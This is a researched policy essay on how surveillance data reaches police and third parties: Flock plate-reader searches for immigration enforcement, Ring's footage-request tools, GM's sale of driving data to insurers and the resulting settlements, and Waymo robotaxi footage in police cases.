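Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) says that it does not. According to the company, customers own and control all their data, ICE has no contract and no direct access, and federal agencies cannot run statewide or national searches. Flock labels federal requests so that local officials can refuse them. Its filters apply automatically in states that prohibit certain searches, such as those for immigration enforcement. A Flock spokesperson has also said that it is the only major plate-reader company without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, to which ICE belongs. Stanley's *Are Police in Your Community Laundering License Plate Data* (2026) gives this comparison some support, reporting that Motorola still shares data directly with federal agencies.

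Even if all of this is true, a local officer with a login can still search on ICE's behalf. The filters, like the logs, depend on the officer admitting the purpose of the search. Some of Flock's assurances are also in dispute. In April 2026 its chief information security officer told the city council in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, that the system did not create a heat map of a person's movements. Marlow and Stanley (2026), in *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils*, treat this as one of a series of lies. The ACLU wants cities to get rid of plate readers, so the word "lies" calls for some caution, but the University of Washington study also lists movement analysis and mapping among Flock's reported features.

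The police have a good case for the cameras. The sheriff's office in St. Johns County, Florida, credits them with recovering 597 stolen vehicles and finding 151 missing people (News4JAX, *St. Johns County license plate readers help recover 597 stolen vehicles*, 2026). The sheriff of Indian River County, also in Florida, credits them with a homicide arrest (Garcia, *Community divided over Flock Safety cameras after Treasure Coast homicide arrest*, 2026). Flock estimates that its cameras helped with more than 1 million investigations in 2025. The Evanston police said that one of the suspicious-looking searches in Danville's log was for a wanted member of a nationwide retail theft ring.

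Flock's estimate is weak evidence, because a camera can "help" with a case that detectives would have solved anyway, and independent researchers disagree with Flock about how effective the readers are. The recovered cars and missing people are more convincing evidence. With a hotlist match, officers learn where a stolen car is while it is still there, which is hard to do otherwise. But none of these successes required an immigration search. A town could in principle keep the alerts for stolen cars and missing people and drop the rest.

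Funding can make it harder to separate immigration enforcement from other uses of license plate readers. In October 2025, Florida gave the St. Johns sheriff's office a million dollars from immigration enforcement funds, and the office uses the money to find missing people and stolen cars, among other things.

### Why the bans and the reason rule failed

Illinois bans the use of plate data for immigration enforcement, yet the log that revealed the immigration searches came from Danville, Illinois. Danville's police chief told 404 Media that the department was not searching on ICE's behalf. This was consistent with the log, because the searches that worried people came from other agencies. Illinois can discipline its own officers for breaking the law, but a Texas officer might not know about it, and the software did not block the search.

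Illinois also requires out-of-state agencies to promise in writing that they won't use the state's data to enforce other states' abortion or immigration laws. California bars sharing plate data across state lines, and Virginia limits its use to certain criminal investigations. The University of Washington researchers cite work suggesting that police regularly violate all three laws.

The rule that officers must give a reason did little to prevent this, because nobody had to approve the reason before the search ran. Police seldom get a warrant for a Flock search, so a judge rarely has the chance to refuse one. Drivers have challenged these warrantless searches as unconstitutional. Sometimes even the officer's own chief doesn't know the purpose of a search. The police chief of Palos Heights, Illinois, could not explain one that an officer on a federal drug task force had labeled "immigration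 violation."

Many local officers now also openly enforce immigration law for ICE under a delegation program called 287(g). ICE has signed cooperative agreements in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). Stanley told 404 Media that this makes many local debates about federal access feel outdated. A ban on federal logins does not stop deputized officers from using their local logins.

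Plate data can reach federal agencies even if a city turns off all sharing in Flock's settings. Stanley describes a federal anti-drug program, High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas, that copies local plate data to federal servers, where other agencies can search it. Cities in Georgia must promise to send the program their data before they can operate readers on state rights of way.

### New limits since 2025

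After the 2025 reports, Flock stopped out-of-state agencies from searching cameras in California, Illinois and Virginia, according to 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool*. In August 2026 Flock announced new auditing tools and a seven-day retention period. S.T.O.P. (2026), the privacy group behind the New York study, called the changes a "crisis PR stunt" and wants a 48-hour limit. Either limit would erase most of the record of Paul's Tuesday trips to the clinic, but ICE could still learn where a hotlisted car was, because the system sends the alert as the car passes.

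By late September 2026, more than 200 cities had ended their contracts with Flock and other plate-reader companies that year, at a rate of more than three a day in August, according to the ACLU. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) connects the backlash to the immigration crackdown. Getting rid of the cameras can take some effort, and Evanston had to cover them up after cancelling its contract. Other places have kept the cameras but restricted data sharing. Twin Falls, Idaho, changed its agreements about a month after the Indiana State Police searched its network for "Immigration (civil/administrative)", according to Termite's *Immigration searches were conducted on Twin Falls Flock network* (2026).

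Florida, whose troopers had often used license plate readers to search for immigrants, ordered the readers off state highways in September 2026 (Hatfield, 2026, *Florida license plate reader removal order raises safety concerns*). The following month, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office said it had an exemption (Hoffman, 2026, *Florida ordered license plate readers off state roads*). Port St. Lucie's police limited their use of the readers to immediate threats to life, which is close to the use that residents are least likely to oppose.

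New York State chose to regulate the police instead of the cameras. Its Local Cops, Local Crimes Act bans formal and informal cooperation with ICE from August 25, 2026, and the attorney general's new Office of Immigrant Trust enforces it. The ban on informal cooperation matters because many of the side-door searches were informal favors. But the office can act only on searches it knows about, so S.T.O.P. wants the state to require police to fully document every search. Some members of Congress have proposed tighter rules for plate readers, and others have proposed a complete ban.

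### Comparison with fleets of AI agents

Robotaxis, like plate readers, record bystanders, and software can make the video searchable by description. Police have already used some Flock cameras to search for people, with phrases such as "person on skateboard", according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. A robotaxi company doesn't need to persuade thousands of towns to share footage, because it controls the footage from all its cars from the start. A company that stores the logs of millions of browser agents likewise controls all of those logs from the start.

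The main difference is that police officers search Flock themselves, whereas a company that runs AI agents can make them request the data it holds. An employee can then refuse a request, narrow it or insist on a warrant. This keeps the outside review that a shared database removes, but it slows down urgent cases such as kidnappings. The company could remove that review by giving police their own logins, and requiring officers to type a reason for a search would be a poor replacement.

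A car is also easier to link to a name than a pedestrian is, because states keep a register of who owns each vehicle. The police can look up a plate number, but they would need facial recognition or other evidence to identify someone who walks past a robotaxi. A browser agent's log is even easier to link to a name, because it usually belongs to an account in the user's name.

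## Doorbell cameras and connected cars

People buy doorbell cameras and cars for their own use, but two manufacturers later gave outsiders a way to get data from these products. Amazon's Ring built tools that let the police ask doorbell owners for video, and General Motors (GM) sold records of its customers' driving to companies that supply data to insurers. Ring owners could refuse a request, but many GM drivers learned of the sales only after an insurer raised their premium or refused to cover them.

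### Ring's request tools

A Ring doorbell lets its owner see and speak to a visitor by phone. It also films whatever is behind the visitor, which on many streets means the sidewalk and the house opposite. Detectives are often more interested in that background than in the visitor. From 2018, Ring made agreements that let police departments email owners near a crime scene to ask for footage. In 2021 it replaced the emails with public posts in its Neighbors app, a feature it called Request for Assistance.

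Owners could ignore these requests, but the police sometimes got video without asking the owner. In July 2022, Amazon told Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts that Ring had given the police footage at least 11 times that year without the owner's consent or a court order. Amazon said that each case involved an imminent danger of death or serious injury. US law permits such disclosures, and in an emergency such as a kidnapping, waiting for a court order could put the victim at risk. Still, Ring itself judged whether the danger was real.

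Ring closed its Request for Assistance tool in January 2024. To get footage, the police could still get a warrant, ask for an emergency disclosure or knock on doors. In 2025 Ring introduced a very similar tool called Community Requests. As Ring (2026) describes it, the police post a request for help with an active investigation, and each owner either picks videos to share or ignores the post. Anyone can search the requests.

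In October 2025, Ring and Flock Safety announced a plan to link Flock's system to Community Requests. They cancelled it on February 12, 2026, before it launched. Ring said the work would have taken "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", and both companies said that no Ring video had ever reached Flock.

Owners would still have decided whether to answer each request, but they could not have controlled where a video went next. Flock says it "has no ability to override" a police department's decision to work with ICE, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026). Someone who sent a clip to help solve a burglary might have helped with a deportation without knowing it. Cancelling the link did not remove this risk, because a department that gets a clip through Community Requests can also pass it on.

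### People in the picture

Ring lets a camera's owner decide whether to share footage with the police, but gives the people in the footage no say. Suppose Helen's neighbor across the street has a Ring doorbell, and the police ask for Tuesday evening's footage because someone broke into a garage. The neighbor sends four clips. One shows the burglar, and the others show a delivery driver, a teenager climbing out of a bedroom window, and Helen coming home with a bag from Northgate Clinic. Helen can look up the request, but it doesn't show whether her neighbor answered or whether she is in the footage.

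The neighbor has little reason to refuse on Helen's behalf, since they lose nothing by sharing and may help catch a burglar. Bystanders therefore have to be protected by limits on the request, such as a short period and a serious crime. Ring limits requests to "active investigations", which could cover a murder or a stolen parcel.

Ring's best evidence for the tool comes from a shooting near Brown University in December 2025. According to Ring, the Providence police posted a Community Request, and within hours seven neighbors had shared 168 videos. One video led to a new key witness, which helped the police find the suspect's vehicle and solve the case. Ring published this account in its post about cancelling the Flock link, when it had a strong reason to present the tool favorably, but the benefit is plausible. Officers going door to door might have found the same seven households, but probably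 not as quickly, and speed mattered because a gunman was at large.

The neighbors sent an average of 24 videos each, and Ring credits a single video with the breakthrough. The other 167 presumably show mostly people who happened to be nearby. Most of those people would probably accept their footage being shared to catch a gunman, but fewer would accept it to find a stolen parcel.

### Search Party

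Ring's Search Party feature looks for lost dogs, and Ring says that it can also track wildfires. When someone reports a missing dog in the app, software checks video from nearby cameras for a match, and Ring asks the owner of the matching camera whether to share the clip. Owners who answer a police request choose which clips to send, but Search Party searches every participating camera first and asks owners only whether to share the matches.

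A 30-second Ring advertisement during the Super Bowl in February 2026 showed cameras tracking a dog through a neighborhood. Many viewers wondered whether Ring would track people the same way, and some said they would turn the feature off. The Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that Ring already sold Familiar Faces, which scans the faces of people in view and compares them with saved faces, and that Ring could combine it with neighborhood searches. Markey urged Amazon to discontinue Familiar Faces.

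The foundation was describing a possibility, not a product. But combining the features would require no new cameras, and owners might not notice the change. It would also affect passers-by, who cannot turn the feature off, far more than owners.

### How GM collected driving data

GM launched OnStar in 1996 to connect drivers with a representative who could send help in an emergency. The system later produced telematics, the location and driving data that a vehicle sends to its maker or an insurer. At first, GM shared this data with insurers only for drivers who agreed. Drivers who are suing the company say it ran an opt-in scheme from 2005, tried and failed to build a central data exchange for insurers, and then arranged low-mileage discounts with individual insurers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2026) describes these allegations, which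 the court had to treat as true at that stage of the case.

Many GM cars had faster data connections from the 2015 model year. In 2016 GM introduced Smart Driver, an OnStar feature that awarded badges for good driving and tracked "streaks". That December, GM agreed to supply Smart Driver data to Verisk, which sells data to insurers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices, later investigated, and GM settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Complaint* describes two programs, Task A and Task B, that ran in the car as soon as the driver switched on the ignition. Task A recorded the car's position, speed and direction every three seconds. Task B recorded events such as hard braking, rapid acceleration, driving above 80 miles per hour and seat-belt use, and sent them to GM at the end of the trip.

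Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said that GM had sold location and driving data "sometimes as often as every three seconds". That describes Task A, but the insurers' suppliers received data from Task B. The table combines details from the FTC's complaint and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026).

| Buyer | What GM supplied | What the buyer used it for |
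|---|---|---|
| Verisk, from 2016 | Names, addresses, vehicle numbers, trips and driving events, without precise location | Driver reports for insurers |
| LexisNexis Risk Solutions, from 2019 | Similar data, plus email addresses and the location of each event | Driver reports for insurers |
| Wejo, a British car-data company, from 2018 | Location every three seconds, and driving events | Licensing to other companies |
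| Jacobs, an American consulting company that bought Wejo's assets in 2024 | Location every three seconds, and driving events | Licensing to other companies |

Wejo's and Jacobs's customers used the location data to plan roads, measure the audience for outdoor advertising and choose sites for shops. GM approved each customer but did not tell drivers who the customers were. At one point, GM also let Wejo's customers see which radio station a driver had on.

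Task A is a clear case of function creep. GM first ran it on a limited number of cars for internal purposes. By 2018, GM's own privacy assessments listed making money from outside buyers as its main purpose. A contract with a buyer then required GM to collect data from more cars, and the program grew from around 500,000 vehicles to about nine million.

Suppose Paul drives Helen to Northgate Clinic in a GM car and the trip takes 25 minutes. Task A would record about 500 positions on the way. The contracts required coordinates precise enough to mark a point within 4.5 inches. Satellite positioning in a car is usually much less accurate than that, but the FTC found that the data could show one car circling a hospital parking garage.

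Task B could also record the clinic visit. LexisNexis received the car's location when the driver switched off the engine, which in practice is where the car is parked. California's lawyers say that LexisNexis never used these locations to rate drivers, and that Verisk's contract barred GM from sending any precise locations. GM told the lawyers that it had sent each company what its contract required.

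### Three screens at the dealership

Most drivers joined Smart Driver while buying a car. The dealer showed them three screens. The first asked them to accept OnStar's terms, and anyone who declined got a warning that this would turn off automatic crash response, emergency services and other features. The second put Smart Driver and maintenance alerts together under one "I Accept" button, so nobody could get the low-tire-pressure warning without having their driving monitored. The third summarized the customer's choices but left out Smart Driver.

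GM added to the confusion about Smart Driver by telling drivers that the data would help them improve their driving and telling dealers to present the feature as a notification about the health of the vehicle. A New York Times reporter investigating the program discovered that she and her husband had enrolled, though they didn't remember the enrollment screen.

Dealers also had reasons to hurry customers through. In *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*, Smalley (2026) reports that state attorneys general allege that employees earned bonuses for enrollments and that GM ranked dealerships against each other. The drivers suing GM say that dealers clicked through the screens themselves, and that LexisNexis guaranteed GM a minimum annual payment if GM supplied data from a certain share of the cars it sold that year. If so, each customer who declined could have brought GM closer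 to losing that guarantee.

The attorneys general also accuse GM of telling more than 370,000 customers that it wasn't monitoring them because they hadn't enrolled, when they had. GM then quietly removed them from the program but allegedly did not retrieve the data it had already sold.

### Driving data in insurance

Verisk and LexisNexis are consumer reporting agencies, companies that compile reports on individuals that others use to make decisions about them. They used the vehicle number to match driving events to a person. The reports typically covered six months, and LexisNexis listed each event with its date and time. Some drivers found hundreds of entries about themselves.

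Many drivers discovered the reports only after an insurer wrote to say it had denied or cancelled their policy, or raised the price, because of something in them. One told GM, "I pay you, now you’re making me pay more to my insurance company."

Pricing insurance by how people drive can be fair. A careful 19-year-old might pay less than other drivers of that age, and a bad driver might have a reason to slow down. A trade association for insurers and another for consumer data companies asked the FTC to drop its proposed ban on GM's sales to reporting agencies, arguing that it would hurt competition for such policies. But the data can be misleading, since a driver may brake hard because of inattention or because a child has run into the road. The reports also identify the car, so if Helen borrowed Paul's car and braked sharply, the event could appear on Paul's report.

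Drivers who choose to share their data can weigh such errors against a discount. But GM's customers thought they were using a tool for improving their driving. They might have driven differently, or declined to use it, if they had known an insurer could see the results.

The effect of these sales on drivers' premiums also depended on state insurance law. California bars insurers from using driving data to set prices. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) reports that GM sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians, but their premiums did not rise as a result. Insurers had not ordered reports on California drivers, probably because they had no lawful use for them. In Michigan, where GM is based, the state insurance department says insurers may use third-party data to set prices, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver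 behavior data for five years*.

California's rule protected drivers from higher premiums even though they did not know about the sales. It did not protect their privacy, because LexisNexis still received the locations where they parked, which could include hospitals, places of worship and protests.

### The FTC order

The FTC announced its case against GM in January 2025. GM replied that it had already discontinued Smart Driver and that its commitments went "above and beyond existing law" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The FTC issued the final order on January 13, 2026 and announced it the next day.

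The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans GM from giving driving or location data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, until January 2031. For 20 years, GM must also get a driver's express consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, with some exceptions. The request must be separate from the privacy policy and state the purpose and the names or types of companies receiving the data. Each unrelated feature needs its own consent, which rules out the single button on the dealership's second screen. GM may not make a service worse because someone refuses, unless the service technically cannot work without the data.

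The order also requires GM to collect no more data than each purpose needs and to publish a schedule for deleting it. GM had 180 days to delete older data, unless the driver agreed to let GM keep it or an exception applied, and it must ask past buyers to delete the data they received. Drivers can request copies of their data and turn off location tracking if their car has the technology. Each violation of a final FTC order can cost a company up to $51,744.

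In its replies to public comments, the FTC (2026) noted that GM owners can still send driving data straight to their insurer through a phone app or a device in the car to get a discount. The ban covers only sharing data with consumer reporting agencies, so GM could apparently also send data directly to an insurer if the driver consented. After five years, GM may sell to those agencies again, also with the driver's consent. This seems a sensible compromise, although a tired customer at a dealership may agree to a clear request almost as quickly as to a vague one.

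The order does not cover cars that businesses, governments or rental companies use. It allows GM to use data without consent to investigate defects and to defend itself against certain lawsuits, and to share data for research if nobody can link it to a person. It also lets GM comply with "lawful governmental requests", so GM could still collect the location of Paul's car for such a request even if he turned off location tracking. The FTC was trying to stop sales to data brokers, and the order does little to limit police access.

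The order imposed no fine and gave drivers no compensation. The FTC told one commenter that the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* prevented it from obtaining money in this case. It also confirmed to the dealers' association that only the GM companies named in the order could be liable for breaking it, so a dealer who clicked "I Accept" for a customer faces no penalty under the order.

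### State and private cases

States have obtained much more money. On May 8, 2026, California and four of its district attorneys announced a $12.75 million settlement with GM, subject to court approval. It bars GM from selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. GM did not admit liability, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office.

California's case is also the first to enforce the state's requirement that companies collect and keep only the data they reasonably need. The state argued that GM had collected data to provide OnStar and then sold it for an unrelated purpose, and that GM had kept the data since 2016, long after OnStar needed it. GM's internal privacy policy set similar limits and required risk assessments, but GM could not produce one for its decision to sell the data to Verisk and LexisNexis.

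On October 29, 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle with 36 attorneys general, led by Oregon and Washington. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026) puts Oregon's share at more than $10.4 million. The settlement requires express consent and, unlike the FTC's order, outside assessments of GM's privacy program. GM must also train dealership staff better so that they don't enroll people without their consent. A GM spokesperson said the agreement concerned a product GM ended in 2024 and reinforced steps the company had already taken.

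The states' claims covered nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. The payment is about $21 per driver, but Michigan has said it includes no restitution for consumers. The penalty is still large compared with GM's earnings from the sales. California's investigators found that GM made about $20 million nationwide from Verisk and LexisNexis, not counting whatever Wejo and Jacobs paid.

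Other cases continue. Texas sued GM in 2024, seeking a jury trial, an order to delete the data and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The private class action in Georgia also names Verisk and LexisNexis. On April 22, 2026, the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed. Riggall (2026) reports in *GM Must Face MDL Wiretap Claims Over OnStar Devices* that the proposed class includes 16 million drivers and that most of the wiretapping claims survived.

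A claim for breach of contract also survived. GM argues that its terms and privacy statement allowed the sharing, according to The Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026), while the drivers say GM went beyond what they had authorized. The case was still pending in November 2026 and could settle whether accepting a long document at a dealership counts as permission.

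### What stopped each practice

Publicity stopped GM from selling data to Verisk and LexisNexis, which supply insurers. The New York Times reported the sales on March 11, 2024, and GM ended them on March 20. California's privacy agency had asked GM about its connected cars in late 2023, but GM left the sales out of its answer. The FTC brought its case ten months after the sales ended. Its order matters because it makes it harder for GM to resume the sales and requires GM to delete old data, which the publicity had not made GM do.

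Publicity also had less effect on the parts of the business that got less attention. When GM announced in April 2024 that it was ending Smart Driver, it did not mention that it had kept sending driving events to Jacobs until April 5. The FTC's complaint gives no end date for the three-second location data.

Ring's changes were its own decisions, although publicity probably influenced them. Ring had faced years of criticism over its work with the police before it closed Request for Assistance. It cancelled the Flock link four days after the Super Bowl, when Flock was also facing criticism over immigration searches. Ring did not cite the advertisement as a reason, and the Associated Press noted that Search Party had nothing to do with Flock. The link had never operated, and Community Requests and Search Party kept running. No order prevents Ring from reviving the link, and it brought back police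 requests less than two years after closing Request for Assistance.

People can object to a practice only if they find out about it. Ring makes its police requests public, and insurers had to tell drivers when a report counted against them. The insurers' notices prompted some drivers to ask for their files and complain to GM. Drivers whose location data helped an advertiser or a retailer choose a site got no notice, which may be why that use drew fewer complaints. An AI agent's user could be in the same position. If the company behind Helen's booking agent sold an advertiser the list of appointments she had turned down, she would probably see different advertisements and never learn why.

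## Robotaxis and robots as sources of police evidence

A Ring owner can decline to send the police a clip, but when a robotaxi films the same sidewalk, the company that runs the car decides what happens to the footage. That video can reach the police in two ways, which news reports often conflate. The police can ask for stored video after a crime, as they have done with Waymo since at least 2019, or the company can watch a trip live and call the police itself, as Waymo did in San Mateo in July 2026. A judge may review a demand for stored video, but nobody outside the company reviews its decision to call.

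### What a Waymo car records

Most of Waymo's cars are Jaguars with up to 29 cameras that cover every direction. The newer Ojai, which Waymo designed as a taxi, has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidar sensors, according to The Next Web. Lidar measures distance with pulses of laser light.

Waymo's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the software uses these sensors to work out where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next and what to do. Lidar and radar can locate a traffic light but cannot detect its color, so the car also needs cameras. Any pedestrian might step off the curb, so the cameras have to film all of them.

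Waymo (2026) says in its privacy policy that it records video inside the car during trips. It records sound there only when a passenger calls support or turns the microphones on. Microphones outside the car detect sirens, and the company says it has safeguards to limit how much speech they pick up.

In its policy, Waymo sets no fixed retention period for video and promises only to keep personal information no longer than "reasonably necessary". It keeps a rider's name, email and trip history while the account is active. If Helen took a Waymo to Northgate Clinic, the company could delete the video of her ride and still have a record that she went there.

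### Warrants for stored video

Ferra.ru's *Камеры роботакси Waymo записывали всё о пассажирах* (2025), a short Russian article that relies on the technology site TechSpot, dates police use of Waymo's footage to 2016, the year it says the company's fleet started in Phoenix. It describes no case from that year, so the date is weakly supported.

A case from 2019 is much better documented. Phoenix New Times' *Chandler Hit-and-Run Highlights Tech Companies’ Cozy Relationship With Police* (2020) describes how the driver of a black Jeep Patriot hit a cyclist in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and fled. A camera at a nearby house filmed the Jeep, but its plate wasn't legible. A detective then got a warrant requiring Waymo to look for any of its vans that had been in an area of about one square mile between 6 and 6:30 that evening, and to send any video of a black Jeep Patriot.

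Waymo sent a clip two weeks later. It shows the Jeep driving past the Waymo van, but the Jeep's plate is not legible there either. The detective then got a warrant for Google to identify people whose devices had been in the area. This is a reverse search, which asks a company to identify people who match a place, time or phrase. Google had not responded when the police suspended the case that November.

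By 2023, police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, had issued warrants for Waymo footage, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* reports at least nine warrants. The true number may be higher because courts can forbid companies to disclose warrants.

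In 2025 the Los Angeles police posted a Waymo clip on YouTube, asking the public to help identify a driver who had hit a pedestrian. The clip was still labelled "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information". Warrants mainly control how the police get a clip. If the police then post it, they also publish footage of any passers-by it shows.

During protests in Los Angeles that year against immigration raids, demonstrators vandalized Waymo cars, apparently because they feared that the police would use the video. Michigan Public reports no evidence that they did. Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* states that police did use robotaxi footage in protest investigations, always after a warrant or subpoena, but it names no case. In *Self-Driving Car Video Footage*, Schneier (2025) connected the protests to the wider question of how such video may be reused, and expected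 the rules to remain in dispute.

Waymo's growth has affected police use of evidence from robotaxis more than any single case. In Chandler, the police were lucky that even one van had been nearby. Through June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, including 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### How Waymo answers requests

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in 2025 that the company would challenge, limit or reject police requests that lacked a valid legal basis or were too broad. Police records from the Phoenix area suggest that it does so. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes a review of 88 Waymo crashes reported to police between September 2020 and December 2024. In 43 of them, a driver left the scene. In several cases, officers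 asked for video, sometimes repeatedly, and never received it.

The refusals are surprising because Waymo was the victim. In Mesa in 2024, an SUV backed into a robotaxi, and Waymo's representative would describe it only as a silver Honda. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous vehicles at George Mason University, suspects that such companies fear their footage would show phantom braking, in which a car brakes for something that isn't there. A former prosecutor suspects that Waymo wants to avoid liability, but neither offered evidence.

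A more ordinary explanation fits the records at least as well. Waymo generally asks for a warrant or court order, and the officers apparently requested the video without one. A detective might not go to a judge over a dented bumper. The missing video also did not always decide the outcome. In one Chandler crash, a passenger photographed the fleeing car's plate and gave it to the police, but the case still went inactive.

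Waymo's written policy allows more disclosure than the company makes in practice. It permits Waymo to disclose personal information to comply with any "legal process, or governmental request", and to protect the safety or property of Waymo, its customers or others. Waymo could therefore start answering informal requests without changing the policy.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing such a change because Waymo does not disclose how often it shares footage, as Gizmodo notes, citing Wired. Gizmodo also reports that the company now tells the public about police requests, which seems inconsistent with the lack of figures. Google includes Waymo in its total of government requests but gives no separate number. Researchers could count Flock searches because police departments held the logs and had to release them. Public-records laws do not cover Waymo's own files, so the Phoenix review had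 to rely on what officers wrote down. Without figures, outsiders cannot tell whether supplying evidence is still an occasional secondary use of the cars' video or has become a regular part of the business.

### The yoga studio burglary

In January 2026 a man took a Waymo to a yoga studio in San Francisco, stole an armful of men's shorts, put them in the trunk and left in the same car. The San Francisco Chronicle reported the theft in June, which is sometimes given as its date. Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* explains why the police still had no suspect.

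Police looking for a thief who used a Waymo did not serve a warrant until April, and by then the company had deleted the cabin video. The exterior footage did not help because, according to Carscoops, Waymo always blurs the faces in it. Engadget's *Police have yet to catch a thief who used a Waymo* reports that the company did hand over the account information, but it did not help police find the thief. Carscoops suggests that the thief may have used stolen credentials or a disposable phone.

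The cabin video would probably have been the best evidence, and the police might have got it if they had asked sooner. In the Chandler case, the detective sought a warrant 25 days after the crash, and the video still existed. Waymo's rules may have changed since 2019, and it may keep street video longer than cabin video. Waymo doesn't publish how long it keeps either, so detectives cannot know how long they have to request it.

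Deleting the video kept the police from catching a burglar, but it also removed footage of everyone else who had ridden in that car around the same time, almost all of whom had stolen nothing. That seems a reasonable trade-off when the crime was stealing a few pairs of shorts, but it would be harder to accept if the passenger had been a kidnapper.

In Los Angeles in 2025, a thief left a grocery store in a Waymo robotaxi. Police officers caught up with the car, forced it to the side of the road and made an arrest without needing any stored video.

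### The call from San Mateo

On July 6, 2026, the two teenagers in San Mateo were drinking in a moving Waymo and firing toy guns that shoot soft, water-filled pellets. Accounts differ on whether software or a person first detected the behavior. The police said that Waymo's systems detected it and triggered a safety response. The Associated Press, as cited by The Next Web, credited the company's remote monitors. Mehta writes in *When Your Self-driving Cab Calls the Cops on You* that the software raised the alarm and an employee watching the live video then contacted the police.

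Waymo did not answer NPR's questions about the incident, so it is unclear whether software or an employee first raised the alarm. This matters to other passengers because if software did, it may be checking every trip for suspicious behavior. If an employee did, someone was already watching two passengers who had not asked for help. Waymo says that staff may watch a live trip in urgent cases, but that does not explain how the company learns that a case is urgent.

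The caller reported a gun being fired from a moving vehicle and said the people inside might be intoxicated. Waymo's staff directed the car to a parking lot and stopped it. NBC Bay Area reported that the monitor told the teenagers the car had mechanical trouble, apparently to keep them there. Officers arrived with a police dog and drew their weapons. They detained the two, searched the car and released the teenagers to their parents without arresting them.

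Waymo's microphones are normally off unless a passenger calls support or turns them on. The employee may therefore have had to decide from silent pictures whether the gun was real. A taxi driver would have heard that it was a toy. Keeping the microphones on would make such mistakes less likely, but Waymo would then be recording every passenger's conversations.

The police said that the teenagers could have left the car at any time. But Waymo tells riders to follow its support staff's instructions in an emergency and to stay in the car unless they urgently need to get out. A passenger who believed the story about mechanical trouble and followed these rules would have stayed in the car until the police arrived.

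Those rules also ban alcohol, weapons and throwing objects from the car. Outside the Phoenix area, nobody under 18 may ride without an adult. The penalties the rules mention are fees and loss of the account. Only the privacy policy covers the police, in its clauses on illegal activity and on protecting people's safety. Few riders are likely to read both documents before a trip.

Even so, the call itself is easy to defend, because an employee who believes that somebody is shooting from a moving car ought to call 911. Security expert Bruce Schneier compared the cameras to a taxi driver's rearview mirror in an interview with NPR. The comparison works for this case, but a driver does not keep a recording that detectives can study later and cannot watch thousands of cabs.

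Waymo disclosed this voluntarily, so its policy of contesting police requests did not apply. The main limit on such calls is the company's own judgment of what is serious. It might call about a gun today and later about a passenger smoking marijuana, which breaks the same rules. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University, said the case may leave riders wondering what triggers a police intervention.

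The California Public Utilities Commission could ask Waymo for a list of what prompts a call to the police and for the number of calls each year. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) shows that in January the company asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan, partly because of the Ojai. By July the commission had asked for more detail on how Waymo handles emergencies and keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars.

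### Delivery robots, vacuums and humanoids

Fewer cases involve other robots. In 2023 it emerged that Serve Robotics, whose sidewalk robots deliver meals in Los Angeles, had given the police video from a robot that two men had tried to steal. As in the Phoenix crashes, the company was the victim, and few people would object to it reporting the attempted theft.

Robots inside homes raise a harder problem, though the best-known incident did not involve the police. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review revealed that contract workers in Venezuela had posted pictures taken by test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum in online groups in 2020. One showed a woman on the toilet. The workers had been labeling the pictures to help train the software. The maker, iRobot, said that the people testing the machines had agreed to send video back. Although the pictures were leaked, the incident showed that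 video from a home can be sent far away for ordinary engineering reasons.

If the maker of Helen's robot stored its video, detectives could get footage of Paul on the sofa from the company without either of them knowing. Police generally need a warrant to enter a home, but they could get this footage without entering because the robot is already inside.

Live viewing could also happen in homes. When 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot Neo in October 2025, it planned for staff to guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned, with the owner's permission. An operator helping with the dishes might see a bag of drugs on the table, or a child with bruises. Many people who would resent a call to the police about the drugs would want one about the child. Companies will need to decide in advance what operators should report, and tell owners.

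Camera glasses are more like phones, because the wearer chooses when to record. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses show a small light while filming, but it only alerts people who notice it and know what it means.

### Streets nobody chose to monitor

A town that buys a license plate reader chooses where to put it. Residents can object to the location, and the town can take the camera down. A robotaxi's route depends on where passengers want to go, so a quiet street with no crime and no cameras may end up on video because a resident ordered a ride, without anyone deciding to film there.

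This makes a small fleet an unreliable source of evidence, but reliability rises quickly as the fleet grows. If robotaxis pass a corner at random times, once an hour on average, the chance that at least one passes during a given half hour is about 39%. At six an hour it is about 95%, and a warrant like the one in Chandler would nearly always produce some video. The police would have this coverage without installing anything or the town ever voting on it.

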